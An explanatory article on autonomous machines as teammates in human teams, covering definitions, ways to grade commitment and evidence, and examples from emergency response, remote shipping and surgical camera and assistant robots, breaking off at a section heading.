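# Autonomous teammates in surgery, military operations and expeditions, and how these settings differ from laboratory tasks

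## What makes a machine a teammate

An autonomous teammate is a machine that holds its own role in a team, decides some of its own actions, and depends on the human members as they depend on it. A human-autonomy team has at least one such machine and at least one person working toward a common goal. The machine can be a robot, such as an arm that holds a camera during surgery, or software that does one job in a flight crew. Surgeons, armed forces and space agencies plan to put machines into team roles that people now fill. Most of what researchers know about such teams comes from short experiments, often computer games with one person and one machine.

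The subject goes by many names, including human-AI teaming, human-agent teaming and human-machine teaming. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023) mapped the literature in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* and found no consistent definition or terminology. Readers therefore have to look at what the machine does in each study or plan, whatever its makers call it.

### Teams and human-autonomy teams

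*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report concerned mainly with military work, draws on research on human teams to define a team as two or more individuals with common goals, assigned roles and interdependence. Interdependence is the degree to which one member's results depend on what the others do. An infantry soldier relies on a helmet and a map, but neither is a team member, since neither has interdependent capabilities or a shared understanding of the task. The report also does not count several people as a team if they report to an officer and receive orders separately.

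O'Neill and colleagues, in *Human–Autonomy Teaming: A Review and Analysis of the Empirical Literature* (online 2020, in print 2022), extended this definition to machines so they could decide which published experiments to include. In their version, people work interdependently with one or more autonomous agents toward a common goal. Each agent has a unique role or set of tasks and has agency, meaning a degree of self-government and self-directed behavior.

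Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, also require agency and interdependence, but add that the machine must communicate, that its messages must let people understand what it intends to do, and that human and machine must share an understanding of the task and of each other's strengths. A game-playing agent that covers its position well but never sends a message could meet O'Neill's definition and fail this one. The difference matters because much of a human member's value comes from teamwork (knowing who needs what, warning others, stepping in) rather than taskwork, which is the job itself.

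Agency separates autonomy from automation. Automation does a narrow, well-defined job within the limits of its programming, while an autonomous system can respond to situations its designers did not anticipate. Lyons and colleagues illustrate the difference with a pilot who treats a sophisticated autopilot as part of the plane's controls, much like the floor buttons in an elevator. The same pilot would probably recoil at flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted wingman. The pilot's life depends on the machine in both cases, but the pilot can easily verify what the autopilot does, whereas the drone would have to decide when to help.

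One part of O'Neill's definition is hard to apply. The full wording, given in *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, the slides of O'Neill's talk on the review, requires that each person and each agent "is recognized as a unique team member". According to the slides, studies did not always establish whether participants saw the agent that way. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey in which about a third of workers called the intelligent technology they used a teammate, while *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review, reports that people tend to view AI as a subordinate. If recognition decided the matter, the same machine could be a teammate on one shift and a tool on the next. An observer can, however, check whether a machine holds a role, makes decisions and depends on others by watching the work.

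### Four arrangements around one camera

In keyhole surgery, for example, the surgeon works with long, thin instruments through small incisions and sees inside the body through an endoscope, a slender tube with a camera and a light (called a laparoscope when used in the abdomen). Both of the surgeon's hands are busy, so an assistant, typically another surgeon, holds the camera. Wagner, Bihlmaier and colleagues (2021), in *A learning robot for cognitive camera control in minimally invasive surgery*, point out that this assistant has to understand and anticipate what the surgeon is doing to give the best view. Assistants also tire, shake and mishear, and engineers have built many devices to replace or relieve them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Coupled Perception Framework for Autonomous Laparoscope Control*, sort the control methods into direct, instrument-based and task-aware.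 These categories correspond roughly to a teleoperated tool, fixed automation and a supervised agent, and none corresponds to a teammate.

Teleoperation is direct remote control of a machine by a person, who makes all the decisions. A teleoperated camera holder has motors and a joystick, pedal or voice interface. According to Gruijthuijsen, Garcia-Peraza-Herrera and colleagues (2022), in *Robotic Endoscope Control Via Autonomous Instrument Tracking*, it usually accepts six instructions: up, down, left, right, zoom in and zoom out. A surgeon who steers by hand has to stop using an instrument. Voice commands avoid that, but *User interfaces for actuated scope maneuvering in surgical systems* puts the typical time for one at two seconds, and background noise can force the surgeon to repeat it. With such a holder, the surgeon takes over the assistant's decisions about where to move the camera.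 In *Ergonomics in handheld and robot-assisted camera control*, a randomized trial of one robotic holder, the surgeon alone became responsible for steering, and the assistant was free to concentrate on holding tissue.

Fixed automation applies a rule that its designers wrote in advance. For a camera, the usual rule is to keep the tip of an instrument in the middle of the picture. When two instruments are visible, Gruijthuijsen and colleagues have the camera follow a weighted average of the two tips:

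s = (1 − w) · s_l + w · s_r

Here s_l and s_r are the positions of the left and right tips, and w is the weight given to the right tip, between 0 and 1. At w = 0.5 the camera aims at the midpoint. The camera stays still when the tips move only slightly, because a constantly moving view would disturb the surgeon. Eight people each used the system to complete a standard training exercise five times without a camera assistant, taking 172 seconds on average.

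Fixed automation of this kind is already on the market. Moon Surgical (2025), a French-American company, announced in March that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared ScoPilot, a feature that makes the laparoscope follow the tip of a chosen instrument. The regulatory filing, reproduced by Innolitics, describes the feature as on-demand and optional, with the surgeon in control of the laparoscope's position.

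A tip-following rule is limited because it uses only the tool's location, not the surgeon's purpose. *Strategy-Supervised Autonomous Laparoscopic Camera Control via Event-Driven Graph Mining* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a camera as a mere "follower", liable to jitter when a tool moves quickly or by accident. The system it presents is a supervised agent, which selects actions according to the situation while a person watches. The surgeon can correct it by voice or override it. Zhou and colleagues searched recordings of operations for recurring ways of handling the camera, then trained a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in both pictures and words, to choose the strategy that fits the live picture and a direction in which to move. A conventional controller sets the size of the movement within safety limits. On silicone models and pig tissue, the system kept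 the view better centered than junior surgeons did, with 35% less error, and cut shaking by 62%.

Wagner and colleagues built a supervised agent that learns from experience. Their robot rates possible camera positions as good, neutral or poor, using a model specific to the current step of the operation, and the surgeon can switch to manual control. On a model of the human abdomen, one surgeon's operations took an average of 1,704 seconds when the robot had learned from human camera work and 1,406 seconds after it trained on another robot's data. After further training, an operation took 1,197 seconds. The same surgeon had averaged 1,325 seconds with a practiced human assistant. The shorter times are encouraging, but the drop from 1,704 to 1,406 seconds was not statistically significant, and the fastest time comes from only one operation.

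People can supervise machines closely or loosely. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, an experiment in which each participant oversaw four software agents that looked for targets, distinguishes advice, consent and veto. Under advice, an agent controlling the camera would suggest a view; under consent, it would move the camera once the surgeon agreed; under veto, it would move the camera unless the surgeon stopped it. All three are forms of shared autonomy, in which the machine carries out some steps and a person chooses, supervises or carries out others. The paper calls its agents teammates even in the manual condition, where they detected objects but did not help identify them. Researchers dispute whether the word suits such machines.

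A camera teammate would take over the assistant's whole role, including the parts that involve other people. It might pull back when blood appeared at the edge of the picture and say why. If the needle and a nearby vessel would not both fit in the frame, it might ask which one mattered more. The dependence has to run both ways, so the surgeon would announce a change of plan early because the camera needed the warning. Colan, Davila and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, reviewed 32 studies of robotic assistants and found most of the technology still in pre-clinical development. Most of the problems they list concern turning a supervised agent into a teammate, including adapting to individual surgeons, following the course of a procedure and exchanging information with the surgeon.

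More autonomy alone will not close that gap. Gruijthuijsen and colleagues object that camera systems designed for full autonomy don't take advantage of the surgeon's presence and leave the surgeon with no instructions to give. Similarly, the warehouse cart described by Lyons and colleagues is highly autonomous, since it chooses its own goals and steers around people, but it isn't a teammate because it has no social relationship with them.

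### Four kinds of interdependence

How closely members depend on each other varies from team to team. Hagemann and Kluge (2017), in *Complex Problem Solving in Teams*, distinguish four patterns of work:

- In pooled interdependence, members work separately and the results add up. Hotel cleaners who each take one floor work this way.
- In sequential interdependence, work passes in one direction. One person washes the dishes and another dries them.
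- In reciprocal interdependence, work goes back and forth, as when a writer and an editor exchange drafts.
- In intensive interdependence, members diagnose, solve problems and coordinate at the same time. Two people carrying a wardrobe around the bend of a staircase have to do this, since every tilt at one end changes the problem at the other.

The need for coordination rises from pooled to intensive work. *Teams in a New Era* adds that people with little interdependence are closer to a "working group" than to a "real" team. The pattern of work helps to show how much a planned machine would have to do as a teammate. A robot that cleaned one ward while people cleaned the others would be doing pooled work and could do it well with almost no teamwork. Holding the camera during an operation is intensive work, because the surgeon and the camera move at the same time and each movement changes what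 the other should do next.

The four patterns miss the finer points of close joint work, according to *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, a study of human-robot teams that calls the intensive type "team" interdependence. The study draws on a further distinction between required and opportunistic dependencies. The surgeon cannot operate without a picture, so this dependency is required. When the assistant mentions a bleeding vessel that the surgeon has not noticed, the help is opportunistic. A job description that covers the picture can easily omit this kind of help.

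### Coordination, awareness and trust

Coordination means getting information and actions to the right team member in the right order and at the right time. In the operating room, the camera view has to shift before the needle leaves the frame, and a warning about bleeding is of little use if it comes a minute late. Lyons and colleagues note that effective human teams tend to "push" information to a colleague who will need it, so that the colleague doesn't have to ask.

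A person has situation awareness when they perceive the relevant things, understand what they mean and predict what will come next. A camera assistant with good situation awareness sees blood, works out where it comes from and expects the view to cloud over.

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, which lets them explain and predict it. Team members have a shared mental model when their pictures of the equipment, the task or one another agree. They do not all need to know everything. Lyons and colleagues observe that pooling all information would be inefficient and would remove the reason for having separate members.

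Trust is a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the act of following the agent or leaving the work to it. Either can occur without the other. A surgeon may distrust a robotic camera but use it because no assistant is free, or trust it but take over to stay in practice. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of how people will use a machine.

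### Where the research came from

The study of human-autonomy teams combines two older lines of research. One of them, research on human teams, goes back to the Hawthorne studies of the 1920s and 1930s. According to Berretta and colleagues, those studies set out to examine physical working conditions and unexpectedly showed that group dynamics affect performance. Much of the research on human teams took place where the teams worked. From the 1950s and 1960s, researchers followed military teams in the field, and others studied submarine crews, Antarctic parties and undersea stations.

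Research on automation began with a different concern, which was how supervising machines affects people. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". As automation becomes more advanced, the human contribution matters more, but the person is less likely to have kept the manual skills needed to make it. Later researchers found a "lumberjack effect", which the National Academies also review. More automation improves results while everything works, but it makes people more dependent on it and can make results worse when something fails.

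The two lines met as machines became capable enough for designers to consider making them team members. The idea of AI as a teammate for human operators dates from at least the 1990s. In one well-known line of experiments, summarized by Lyons and colleagues, researchers gave a software agent one of the three roles in a simulated drone crew of pilot, navigator and sensor operator. Simulation let them repeat the same mission with many crews and record every message, without the danger of testing an unproven machine on a real mission.

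The limitations O'Neill lists for the reviewed research include its laboratory setting, with student teams assembled for the study, simulated tasks and limited consequences. Few of the studies took place in the field. The National Academies doubt that measures of explainability from research settings will carry over to military operations. They argue that a computer scientist can question an algorithm at leisure after a test, but a team member in a life-and-death situation must understand it and act at once. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a 2026 review, reports that autonomous surgical cameras still perform poorly when there is sudden bleeding, smoke from cauterizing instruments or an object blocking the view. Exercises on plastic models can leave out all of these conditions.

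## How to judge whether a setting expects an autonomous teammate

A forecast that fire departments or shipping companies will work with autonomous teammates contains three claims: the machine will have a teammate's role, someone has committed to using it, and it works. A reader can check each claim separately, starting with the role, because a purchase or a successful trial is evidence only about the job the machine did.

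### Checking the role

A reader can judge the machine's role by asking who waits for its results, what it needs from people, and what happens when either side changes the plan halfway through. Reciprocal interdependence, where work goes back and forth, or intensive interdependence, where everyone adjusts at once, suggests a teammate's role. If the machine's results are only added to everyone else's, or pass in one direction, a tool is usually enough. A drone that sends a dispatcher video of a car crash is a tool in this sense, even if its maker calls it a partner.

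A teammate must decide some of its own actions as well as be interdependent with others. A machine can be autonomous in one action and no other, so the word "autonomous" in a product's name is not enough to judge by. The National Academies therefore consider both whom an agent is autonomous from and what it is autonomous to do. For example, space hardware that enters a protective "safe mode" by itself when it detects a fault has high autonomy for that action, whereas a person who may act only on an order has low autonomy for the action ordered.

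### Grading commitment and demonstration

Commitment is how firmly someone has undertaken to use the machine. Demonstration is how far anyone has shown that it works. Each has four grades:

| Grade | Commitment | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A remark in a paper or interview | A bench test of the machine or its parts |
| 2 | An official plan by the organization that would use it | A simulation |
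| 3 | A funded program | A trial in field conditions |
| 4 | A purchase | Routine use |

Averaging the two grades would hide whether a setting lacks commitment or evidence. A 4 for commitment and a 1 for demonstration means that an organization has bought a machine before there is enough evidence that it works. If commitment is 1 and demonstration is 3, the machine may work well but never reach a team because nobody has agreed to pay for it.

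Each grade applies to only one role. A fire department that buys a remote-controlled hose carrier has committed only to a machine in that role. A later model that picks its own route and warns the crew about a weak floor would need new grades in both columns.

A trial is hard to interpret unless someone wrote down beforehand what the machine should be able to do. The National Academies propose a measure for this, which they call the over-promise rate:

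over-promise rate = situations in which the machine falls short of expectations ÷ all relevant situations in which it takes part

Suppose a maker offers a robot for searching smoke-filled rooms, and it fails in 10 of 40 drills, a failure rate of 0.25. The maker can lower the rate by improving the robot or by promising less. The committee gives the example of an analog watch, which people trust because they expect it only to show the right time. It contrasts promising less with marketing, which sets expectations high to attract research money or buyers.

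### Who is making the forecast

Sellers have the most obvious interest. In October 2026, the company FireDome issued a press release, *FireDome Bolsters Autonomous Wildfire Defense with U.S. Operations* (Baker, 2026), announcing a US demonstration site for real-world testing of its "autonomous wildfire defense system". Such an announcement is evidence that the seller is committed to the system, but not that a fire department is, and a test site opens before it has produced any results.

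Sellers can also benefit from claiming little autonomy for their machines. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman quotes the maker of the da Vinci surgical system as insisting that "Robots don't perform surgery." That is accurate for a teleoperated machine, but it also suits the manufacturer because it leaves responsibility for the operation with the surgeon.

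Researchers and their funders have interests too. Funke, Lyons and colleagues (2022) open their editorial, *Teamwork in human-machine teaming*, by calling true human-machine teaming "an impending possibility". Several of them work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, so they are well placed to know what the Air Force wants, and they have a professional stake in such teaming becoming real. Their remark is better evidence of interest within the Air Force than of what machines can do, and it is only weak evidence of commitment.

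The list of "expected applications" at the start of many papers is even weaker evidence. Authors use the introduction to explain why their study matters, so they have reason to name as many promising fields as they can. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* opens with diagnosis in healthcare, predictive maintenance in factories, traffic routing and fraud detection, and cites one work for each sector. The list doesn't describe any roles, and software can flag a suspicious payment without being a teammate. The review's findings come from a separate body of 104 experiments and other empirical studies, whose quality the authors did not formally grade. A sector's appearance in the opening list therefore doesn't show how well researchers have tested a teammate there.

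### Emergency response

Fire departments already use robots, mainly as tools. The Los Angeles City Fire Department most values its remotely operated robot for keeping crews out of conditions they might not survive, according to Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026). The robot can do this because the person who makes the decisions stands somewhere safer. New York's department has enough experience with robots to advise others, and the same trade magazine reports its advice in *Fire Departments Considering a Robotics Program Benefit from Lessons Learned by FDNY* (2026). Firefighters also describe robots as tools, as in Baker's *Firefighting Robots: A New, Mobile Tool in the Toolbox* (2026), which covers machines that spray water, clear debris and enter hazardous places. Such robots can score a 4 in both columns as remotely operated equipment, but they score nothing as teammates.

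Zoria (2026) reports in *Ukraine's new 1.3-ton robot firefighter shoots water up to 50 meters* that Ukraine's emergency service worked with the company Rovertech on a 1.3-ton firefighting robot that throws water up to 50 meters and can carry wounded people out of danger. Rescuers had received the company's first model the year before. By helping design a second model rather than only buying a finished product, the service has made a firm commitment. But weight, range and carrying capacity only describe the robot as equipment, and judging it as a teammate would also require knowing who decides where it drives.

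In August 2026, officials in Flagstaff, Arizona, were "exploring" a three-drone program, according to FireRescue1's *Ariz. city officials consider drones as first responders for fire, police calls* (2026). The drones would locate smoke, assess crashes and medical emergencies, and send dispatchers information before crews arrived. The program rates a 1 on the commitment scale until the city adopts a plan or a budget. Information would also flow mostly one way, from the drones to the people.

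Prize competitions offer money for more autonomous machines. Violante (2026) reports in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* that the University of Maryland's RoboScout team won $1.5 million in the Triage Challenge run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. The team used drones and Spot, a four-legged robot, for triage, which means sorting casualties by how urgently they need treatment. The prize supports a score of 3 for commitment to research, though it does not oblige any ambulance service to buy the robots. For demonstration, a contest falls between a simulation and a field trial because the robots are real, but the organizers set the rules and scoring, and no patient's survival depends on the result.

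The robots' role in triage could develop in two ways. If they deliver a list of casualties and medics work through it, the interdependence is sequential. If medics also use their findings to send the robots back for another look, and the robots interrupt medics when a casualty's condition worsens, the interdependence is reciprocal and the robots begin to resemble teammates.

In wildfire response, a machine can be autonomous without working much with people. In September 2026, XPRIZE (2026), a foundation that runs technology competitions, named the awardees of an $11 million contest with a track called Autonomous Wildfire Response. A machine that found and put out a fire before any crew arrived would make many decisions alone but hardly depend on people during the job, so it could be very valuable and still score poorly as a teammate.

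Full teammates in emergency response appear mostly in scenarios and experiments. A report by ARLIS (2022), a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, describes two disaster-response teams in which people communicate with AI systems and depend on them, and presents both as "a glimpse into the future". One of its examples of the benefits of teaming comes from outside emergency response. It is centaur chess, in which a person and a program play as one side. Researchers have also tested teams on simulated rescue tasks, which supports a score of 2 for demonstration.

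Machines have had a more limited role in actual disaster work. After a condominium collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, people from military and police agencies responded with trained search dogs and drones. The National Academies cite the response as an example of interdependent roles. The drones proved useful as a source of material for human analysts, but people had to process their data by hand after each flight.

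### Remotely operated ships

A remotely operated ship has some or all of its operators in a control center on shore, but the term doesn't specify how much of the decision-making is automated. If an operator steers through a data link, this is teleoperation. If the ship holds its course and avoids traffic while the operator watches and can intervene, it is shared autonomy. A ship's navigation system would become a teammate if it handled part of the watch, reported its planned actions to the operator, and relied on the operator's knowledge to choose well.

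Work on a ship's bridge suits that last role because it depends on people correcting each other. Josten (2026), in *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, gives two accidents as examples. In 2017 the American destroyer *USS Fitzgerald* failed to give way to the container ship *ACX Crystal* and collided with it, partly because of poor communication between the destroyer's bridge and its combat information center. In 2018 the Norwegian frigate *Helge Ingstad* hit the tanker *Sola TS*. Josten suggests that the bridge team had settled on a wrong understanding of the situation and looked for information that confirmed it. This is an interpretation of the crew's thinking, but it shows that a machine sharing the watch would have to point out when the radar picture and the crew's plan disagreed, as well as supply the picture.

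An autonomous teammate could introduce new errors. Josten distinguishes errors of omission, in which operators miss a problem because the automation didn't alert them properly, from errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong instruction from it. Human supervisors, whom planners sometimes present as the safeguard for unmanned ships, offer weak protection if they have lost track of events.

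Josten's review covers 51 publications from 2010 to 2025, and human-autonomy teaming is one of its five themes. This shows sustained research interest, which rates a 1 for commitment to a maritime teammate. A company's order for a ship steered from shore rates a 4 for commitment to remote operation. The order would count as commitment to a teammate only if the specification assigned some of the watchkeeping to the ship's software and stated what the software and the operator must do for each other.

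Josten asks for demonstration through long-term studies and tests of specific changes in real operations. Researchers have yet to establish how these teams perform over long periods at sea. A successful crossing would not show this, because a ship can complete a quiet voyage without the operator and the software ever having to resolve a disagreement. A test in which the data link fails and the ship reaches safety alone would not show it either, because it would demonstrate the ship's autonomy after the operator and the software had stopped working together.

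### The dispute over the word "teammate"

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces this disagreement to two pioneers of computing. J. C. R. Licklider imagined a partnership between people and computers, while Douglas Engelbart wanted computers to amplify human intellect. Bruni et al. observe that later debate has become a rigid choice between "tools" and "teammates".

*Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) reports a laboratory experiment with 56 people, in which those who were told they were interdependent with a computer came to feel they were on a team with it. By 2007, Clifford Nass, a Stanford researcher, had become a critic of treating machines as teammates. He and Victoria Groom argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and will reject them from teams. They also warned that calling a robot a teammate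 leads people to expect that it can fill a human role, and that people react badly when it can't. The two positions are compatible. If telling people they are interdependent with a computer can make them feel they are on a team with it, that feeling is poor evidence that the computer can do a teammate's work.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has two main objections to the idea of computers as teammates. The first is that computers are not legally or morally accountable, and he thinks they never will be. He approves of the US Air Force's change from "unmanned" to "remotely piloted" vehicles because the new term makes clear who is responsible for the mission. The second is that engineers who aim for a teammate tend to copy human abilities and neglect what computers do better. In one rescue project, the designers had a robot send text messages describing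 its camera's view, although a photo or video would have given the operators more detail sooner. Shneiderman prefers "tele-bots" for devices under human control and "supertools" for technology that extends what people can do.

Later critics focus on power and credit. Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson argue that collaborators have similar status, as agents capable of comparable intentions or responsibility. According to the summary in CASSIS's *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), they hold that a machine may have wide freedom in how it pursues its goals, but people always choose those goals. Those people may be an employer whose interests differ from those of the worker using the machine. Sarkar argues in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"* (2023) that calling an AI system a collaborator also obscures the people who label its training data and gives the system credit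 for their work. A chisel involves a toolmaker and a user, but an AI system usually involves data labelers as well.

The National Academies accept that these arguments have merit but keep the word. They use it to mean that members depend on each other, without implying equal ability, responsibility or authority, and they say the human should be in charge. They note that armed forces have long worked with birds and other animals. A dog or drone can help a search team without searching the way a person does. The committee acknowledged in 2022 that AI systems fell well short of being effective teammates, but saw value in stating the criteria for one so that designers could work toward them.

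This answers the objection about responsibility, since a team in the committee's sense can include members who bear no responsibility. It answers the objection about expectations less well, because other researchers use the word to mean more than interdependence. Berretta and colleagues reserve "teaming" for highly interdependent collaboration that also includes social bonding. Lyons and colleagues report a definition of "teammate-likeness" that includes how far a person sees the machine as altruistic and benevolent. Someone who reads the word in a brochure cannot know that its author meant only interdependence.

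Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, takes a position between the two. He proposes that professionals in medicine and war at first treat autonomous, hard-to-understand systems much as handlers treat working dogs, learning how the systems behave and remaining responsible for the results. He acknowledges that machines differ from animals in many ways, and sees the comparison as a starting point from which people might come to see these systems as collaborators.

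### What the dispute changes in practice

Suppose a fire department is buying a search robot. If Shneiderman is right, the department should focus on sensors, displays and controls, and prioritize live video over the ability to converse. It should train and certify operators, and test how quickly an operator with the robot finds a victim. Its manuals should not call the robot a "teammate", because a firefighter might then wait for help the robot cannot give.

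If the National Academies are right, that specification is incomplete. The department also has to state which warnings the robot must give without being asked, how the crew tells it about a change of plan, and who takes over when the robot or a firefighter cannot continue. The crew has to train with the robot as a group, and the test has to include a blocked corridor or a lost signal, because team members should back each other up. Wood's approach would add time for a handler to learn how that particular system behaves and what its limits are.

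All three would leave a person responsible, so a department can assign responsibility without first choosing among them. The specification should depend on the robot's role. A robot that photographs a building before anyone enters can follow Shneiderman's advice with little loss. If a robot moves through the smoke with the crew, a specification limited to sensors and controls would leave out the warnings and handovers the firefighters depend on.

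## Surgery

Surgeons work in small teams whose members depend closely on one another. The surgeon leads, an assistant holds tissue out of the way, and a scrub nurse or surgical technologist passes instruments. An anesthesia team keeps the patient unconscious and watches vital signs, while a circulating nurse brings supplies from outside the sterile area. Keyhole surgery also needs someone to hold the camera. *Mechanizing the Laparoscope Operator in Sleeve Gastrectomy* (Inamine and Uesato, 2026) reports that the standard keyhole team in Japan includes three doctors (surgeon, first assistant and camera operator). Japan is short of gastrointestinal surgeons, which gives hospitals a reason to free the camera operator for other work.

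When a surgeon uses a robot, the surgeon usually sits at a console away from the operating table, and a bedside assistant stays with the patient. In the pig operations that Liang, Thareja and colleagues (2026) report in *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*, this assistant steered the camera, held back tissue, cleaned the lens and adjusted instruments.

Engineers propose machines for three roles: holding the camera; assisting with tissue, thread or instruments; and performing a step of the operation, such as clipping a vessel. Holding the camera and assisting are both intensive work. A machine that performs a step mostly takes turns with the surgeon, who prepares the site, hands over control and takes it back afterwards.

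### Levels of autonomy and the robots in hospitals

Researchers often describe surgical robots on a six-level scale modeled on the one for self-driving cars. It runs from fully manual control at level 0 to complete autonomy at level 5, as *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Gastric Cancer Surgery* explains. Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues published a widely used version in 2017:

- Level 0, no autonomy: the surgeon makes every movement, either by hand or through a teleoperated robot.
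- Level 1, robot assistance: the surgeon stays in continuous control while the machine guides or limits the movement.
- Level 2, task autonomy: the robot carries out a task that the surgeon starts, such as a row of stitches.
- Level 3, conditional autonomy: the robot proposes plans, and the surgeon chooses or approves one.
- Level 4, high autonomy: the robot makes medical decisions while a doctor supervises.
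- Level 5, full autonomy: the robot operates without a person.

The scale measures how independently of the surgeon a robot can operate. A high level therefore does not make a robot a better teammate, since at level 5 the robot would operate without a surgeon.

Most commercial surgical robots are still at level 0, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*. The best known, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, is a teleoperated system rather than an autonomous teammate, and its arms reproduce the movements a surgeon makes at the console. Surgeons used it for about 3.15 million procedures in 2025, a company figure cited by Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*.

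Autonomy has advanced further in procedures with a predictable structure, such as orthopedic surgery and radiosurgery, than in soft-tissue surgery, where the tissue changes shape as the surgeon pulls and cuts. Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* that autonomous soft-tissue surgery remains largely confined to academic research.

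The camera is a partial exception, since Moon Surgical already sells ScoPilot, a feature that makes the camera follow the tip of an instrument. ScoPilot runs on Maestro, a robot with two arms that hold instruments and a camera. The company says more than 1,100 patients have been treated with Maestro, according to Fierce Biotech's *Moon Surgical enters new phase, updating robots with AI connectivity*. That count covers every use of the robot, including any in which the arms served only as holders, so it doesn't measure how often the camera moved by itself. For the regulatory filing, the company tested ScoPilot's image recognition on recorded videos and ran the system's other tests at the bench, according to Innolitics.

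### Autonomous camera holders

In September 2025 a surgeon in Santiago, Chile, removed a patient's gallbladder without a human camera assistant. *AI-guided cameras make solo surgery possible in step towards surgical automation* (Reuters, 2025) reports that software tracked his instruments and adjusted the camera angle. The surgeon, Ricardo Funke, said afterwards, "I did it alone with the robot" (GDN Online). The operation shows that such a camera can work in surgery on a patient, but one successful case is little evidence of how it performs when something goes wrong.

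*An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* (Gao, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an autonomous camera during two complete kidney removals in live pigs. The software identifies the current step of the operation and which instrument is doing what to which tissue. It then estimates what the surgeon is attending to, using patterns the researchers found by tracking surgeons' eyes, and decides whether to move the camera. The camera centers the cutting instrument while the surgeon dissects, but keeps a wide, steady view while the surgeon clears tissue away, even if an instrument briefly leaves the picture.

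A surgeon with 27 years' experience finished in 16.2 minutes, and the camera worked without intervention for 90.8% of that time. People stepped in only to wipe the lens. A surgeon with five years' experience took 35.4 minutes and had to intervene four times. The camera worked without intervention for 76.6% of that operation, during which the pig's bowel swelled until it resembled the connective tissue in the training images. The surgeon was only steadying the bowel with an ultrasonic scalpel, but the software classified the action as cutting. The camera moved in, touched the bowel and dirtied its lens, but caused no visible injury. The software's only input was the video, so the surgeon could correct the mistake only by taking over, whereas a human assistant could have asked what the tissue was.

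The researchers also compared the autonomous camera with a human assistant. They report 21.0 minutes with the human and 25.8 minutes with the camera, and attribute the difference mainly to lens wiping. However, 25.8 is the average of the two autonomous operations, which different surgeons performed on different pigs. The human-assisted operation was on the second pig's other kidney, so a closer comparison is with the autonomous operation on that pig, which took 35.4 minutes. One pair of operations cannot show how much of the 14.4-minute gap was due to the camera, especially since the bowel swelled in one of them.

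The autonomous camera framed the operation better than the human assistant did. During one stage, it kept the scalpel's working area near the center of the view 78% of the time, compared with 46% for the assistant. Surgeons also reported less mental and physical effort with the autonomous camera. However, the operation was not faster, so measures of the image cannot replace measures of the team's results.

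In a separate test on a model of the abdomen, a surgeon completed a simulated gallbladder procedure in an average of 121.6 seconds with the autonomous camera and 110.2 seconds with an expert human assistant. Gao and colleagues say the expert saved time by starting to move the view to the next area before the surgeon had finished in the current one. The expert had long worked with that surgeon, which probably made the surgeon's next move easier to predict.

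*Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a human assistant who combines the camera picture with the surgeon's spoken instructions and the forces on the camera. The paper's robot uses the picture and the forces. It follows instruments automatically, but the surgeon can also drag it by a handle that responds only to a firm grip, so an accidental bump does not move the view. The surgeon can correct the camera quickly with the handle but cannot use it to explain the correction. The researchers tested the robot on a model and in live pigs.

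### Assistants that handle tissue and thread

Holding the camera is easier to automate than a surgical assistant's other tasks because those tasks involve touching the patient. Of the 32 studies of autonomous assistants that Colan and colleagues reviewed, 69% were about camera guidance and 31% were about tools. The tools pulled tissue aside, kept it taut during a cut, removed blood by suction or helped with stitches. In one of these studies, automating part of the needle handling shortened suturing time by 20%.

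All 32 studies used models, simulations or tissue outside the body. The reviewers excluded 64 other articles after reading them in full, 41 of them because they reported nothing about human factors, such as the surgeon's workload. Researchers in this field therefore often test whether an assistant robot works without testing what it is like to work with. Yee and colleagues cite a more realistic trial by another group, in which a robot used skills learned in simulation to hold back tissue, pick up gauze and place clips in a live animal.

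*Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) examines suture following, a small job that a human assistant does throughout an operation. As the surgeon sews, the assistant holds the loose thread taut and out of the way. The study uses imitation learning, which trains a neural network to reproduce recorded demonstrations, and concludes that this kind of collaborative assistance is feasible. The job is simple but requires close coordination with the surgeon, because every stitch changes where the thread should go and how hard to pull it.

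Assistant robots have also been used in operations on patients. *Clinical advantages of a new collaborative assistant robot* compares appendix and gallbladder removals using one such robot, ANSUR, with conventional keyhole surgery and finds largely equal outcomes. However, the comparison is biased in the robot's favor because its appendix patients had fewer complicated cases and its gallbladder patients had fewer emergencies.

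Hospitals are interested partly because they lack staff. Lee Health, a US hospital group that adopted Maestro, reported that it could do without one technologist or other provider per case, according to OrthoSpineNews' *Moon Surgical Launches Maestro™ Platform at Lee Health*. The article carries the manufacturer's announcement, so the claim deserves caution. Even if the saving is real, it shows only that the robot can take over the holding. Someone else on the team must do whatever else the missing person did, such as noticing a problem or fetching an instrument early.

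### SRT-H and the pig gallbladders

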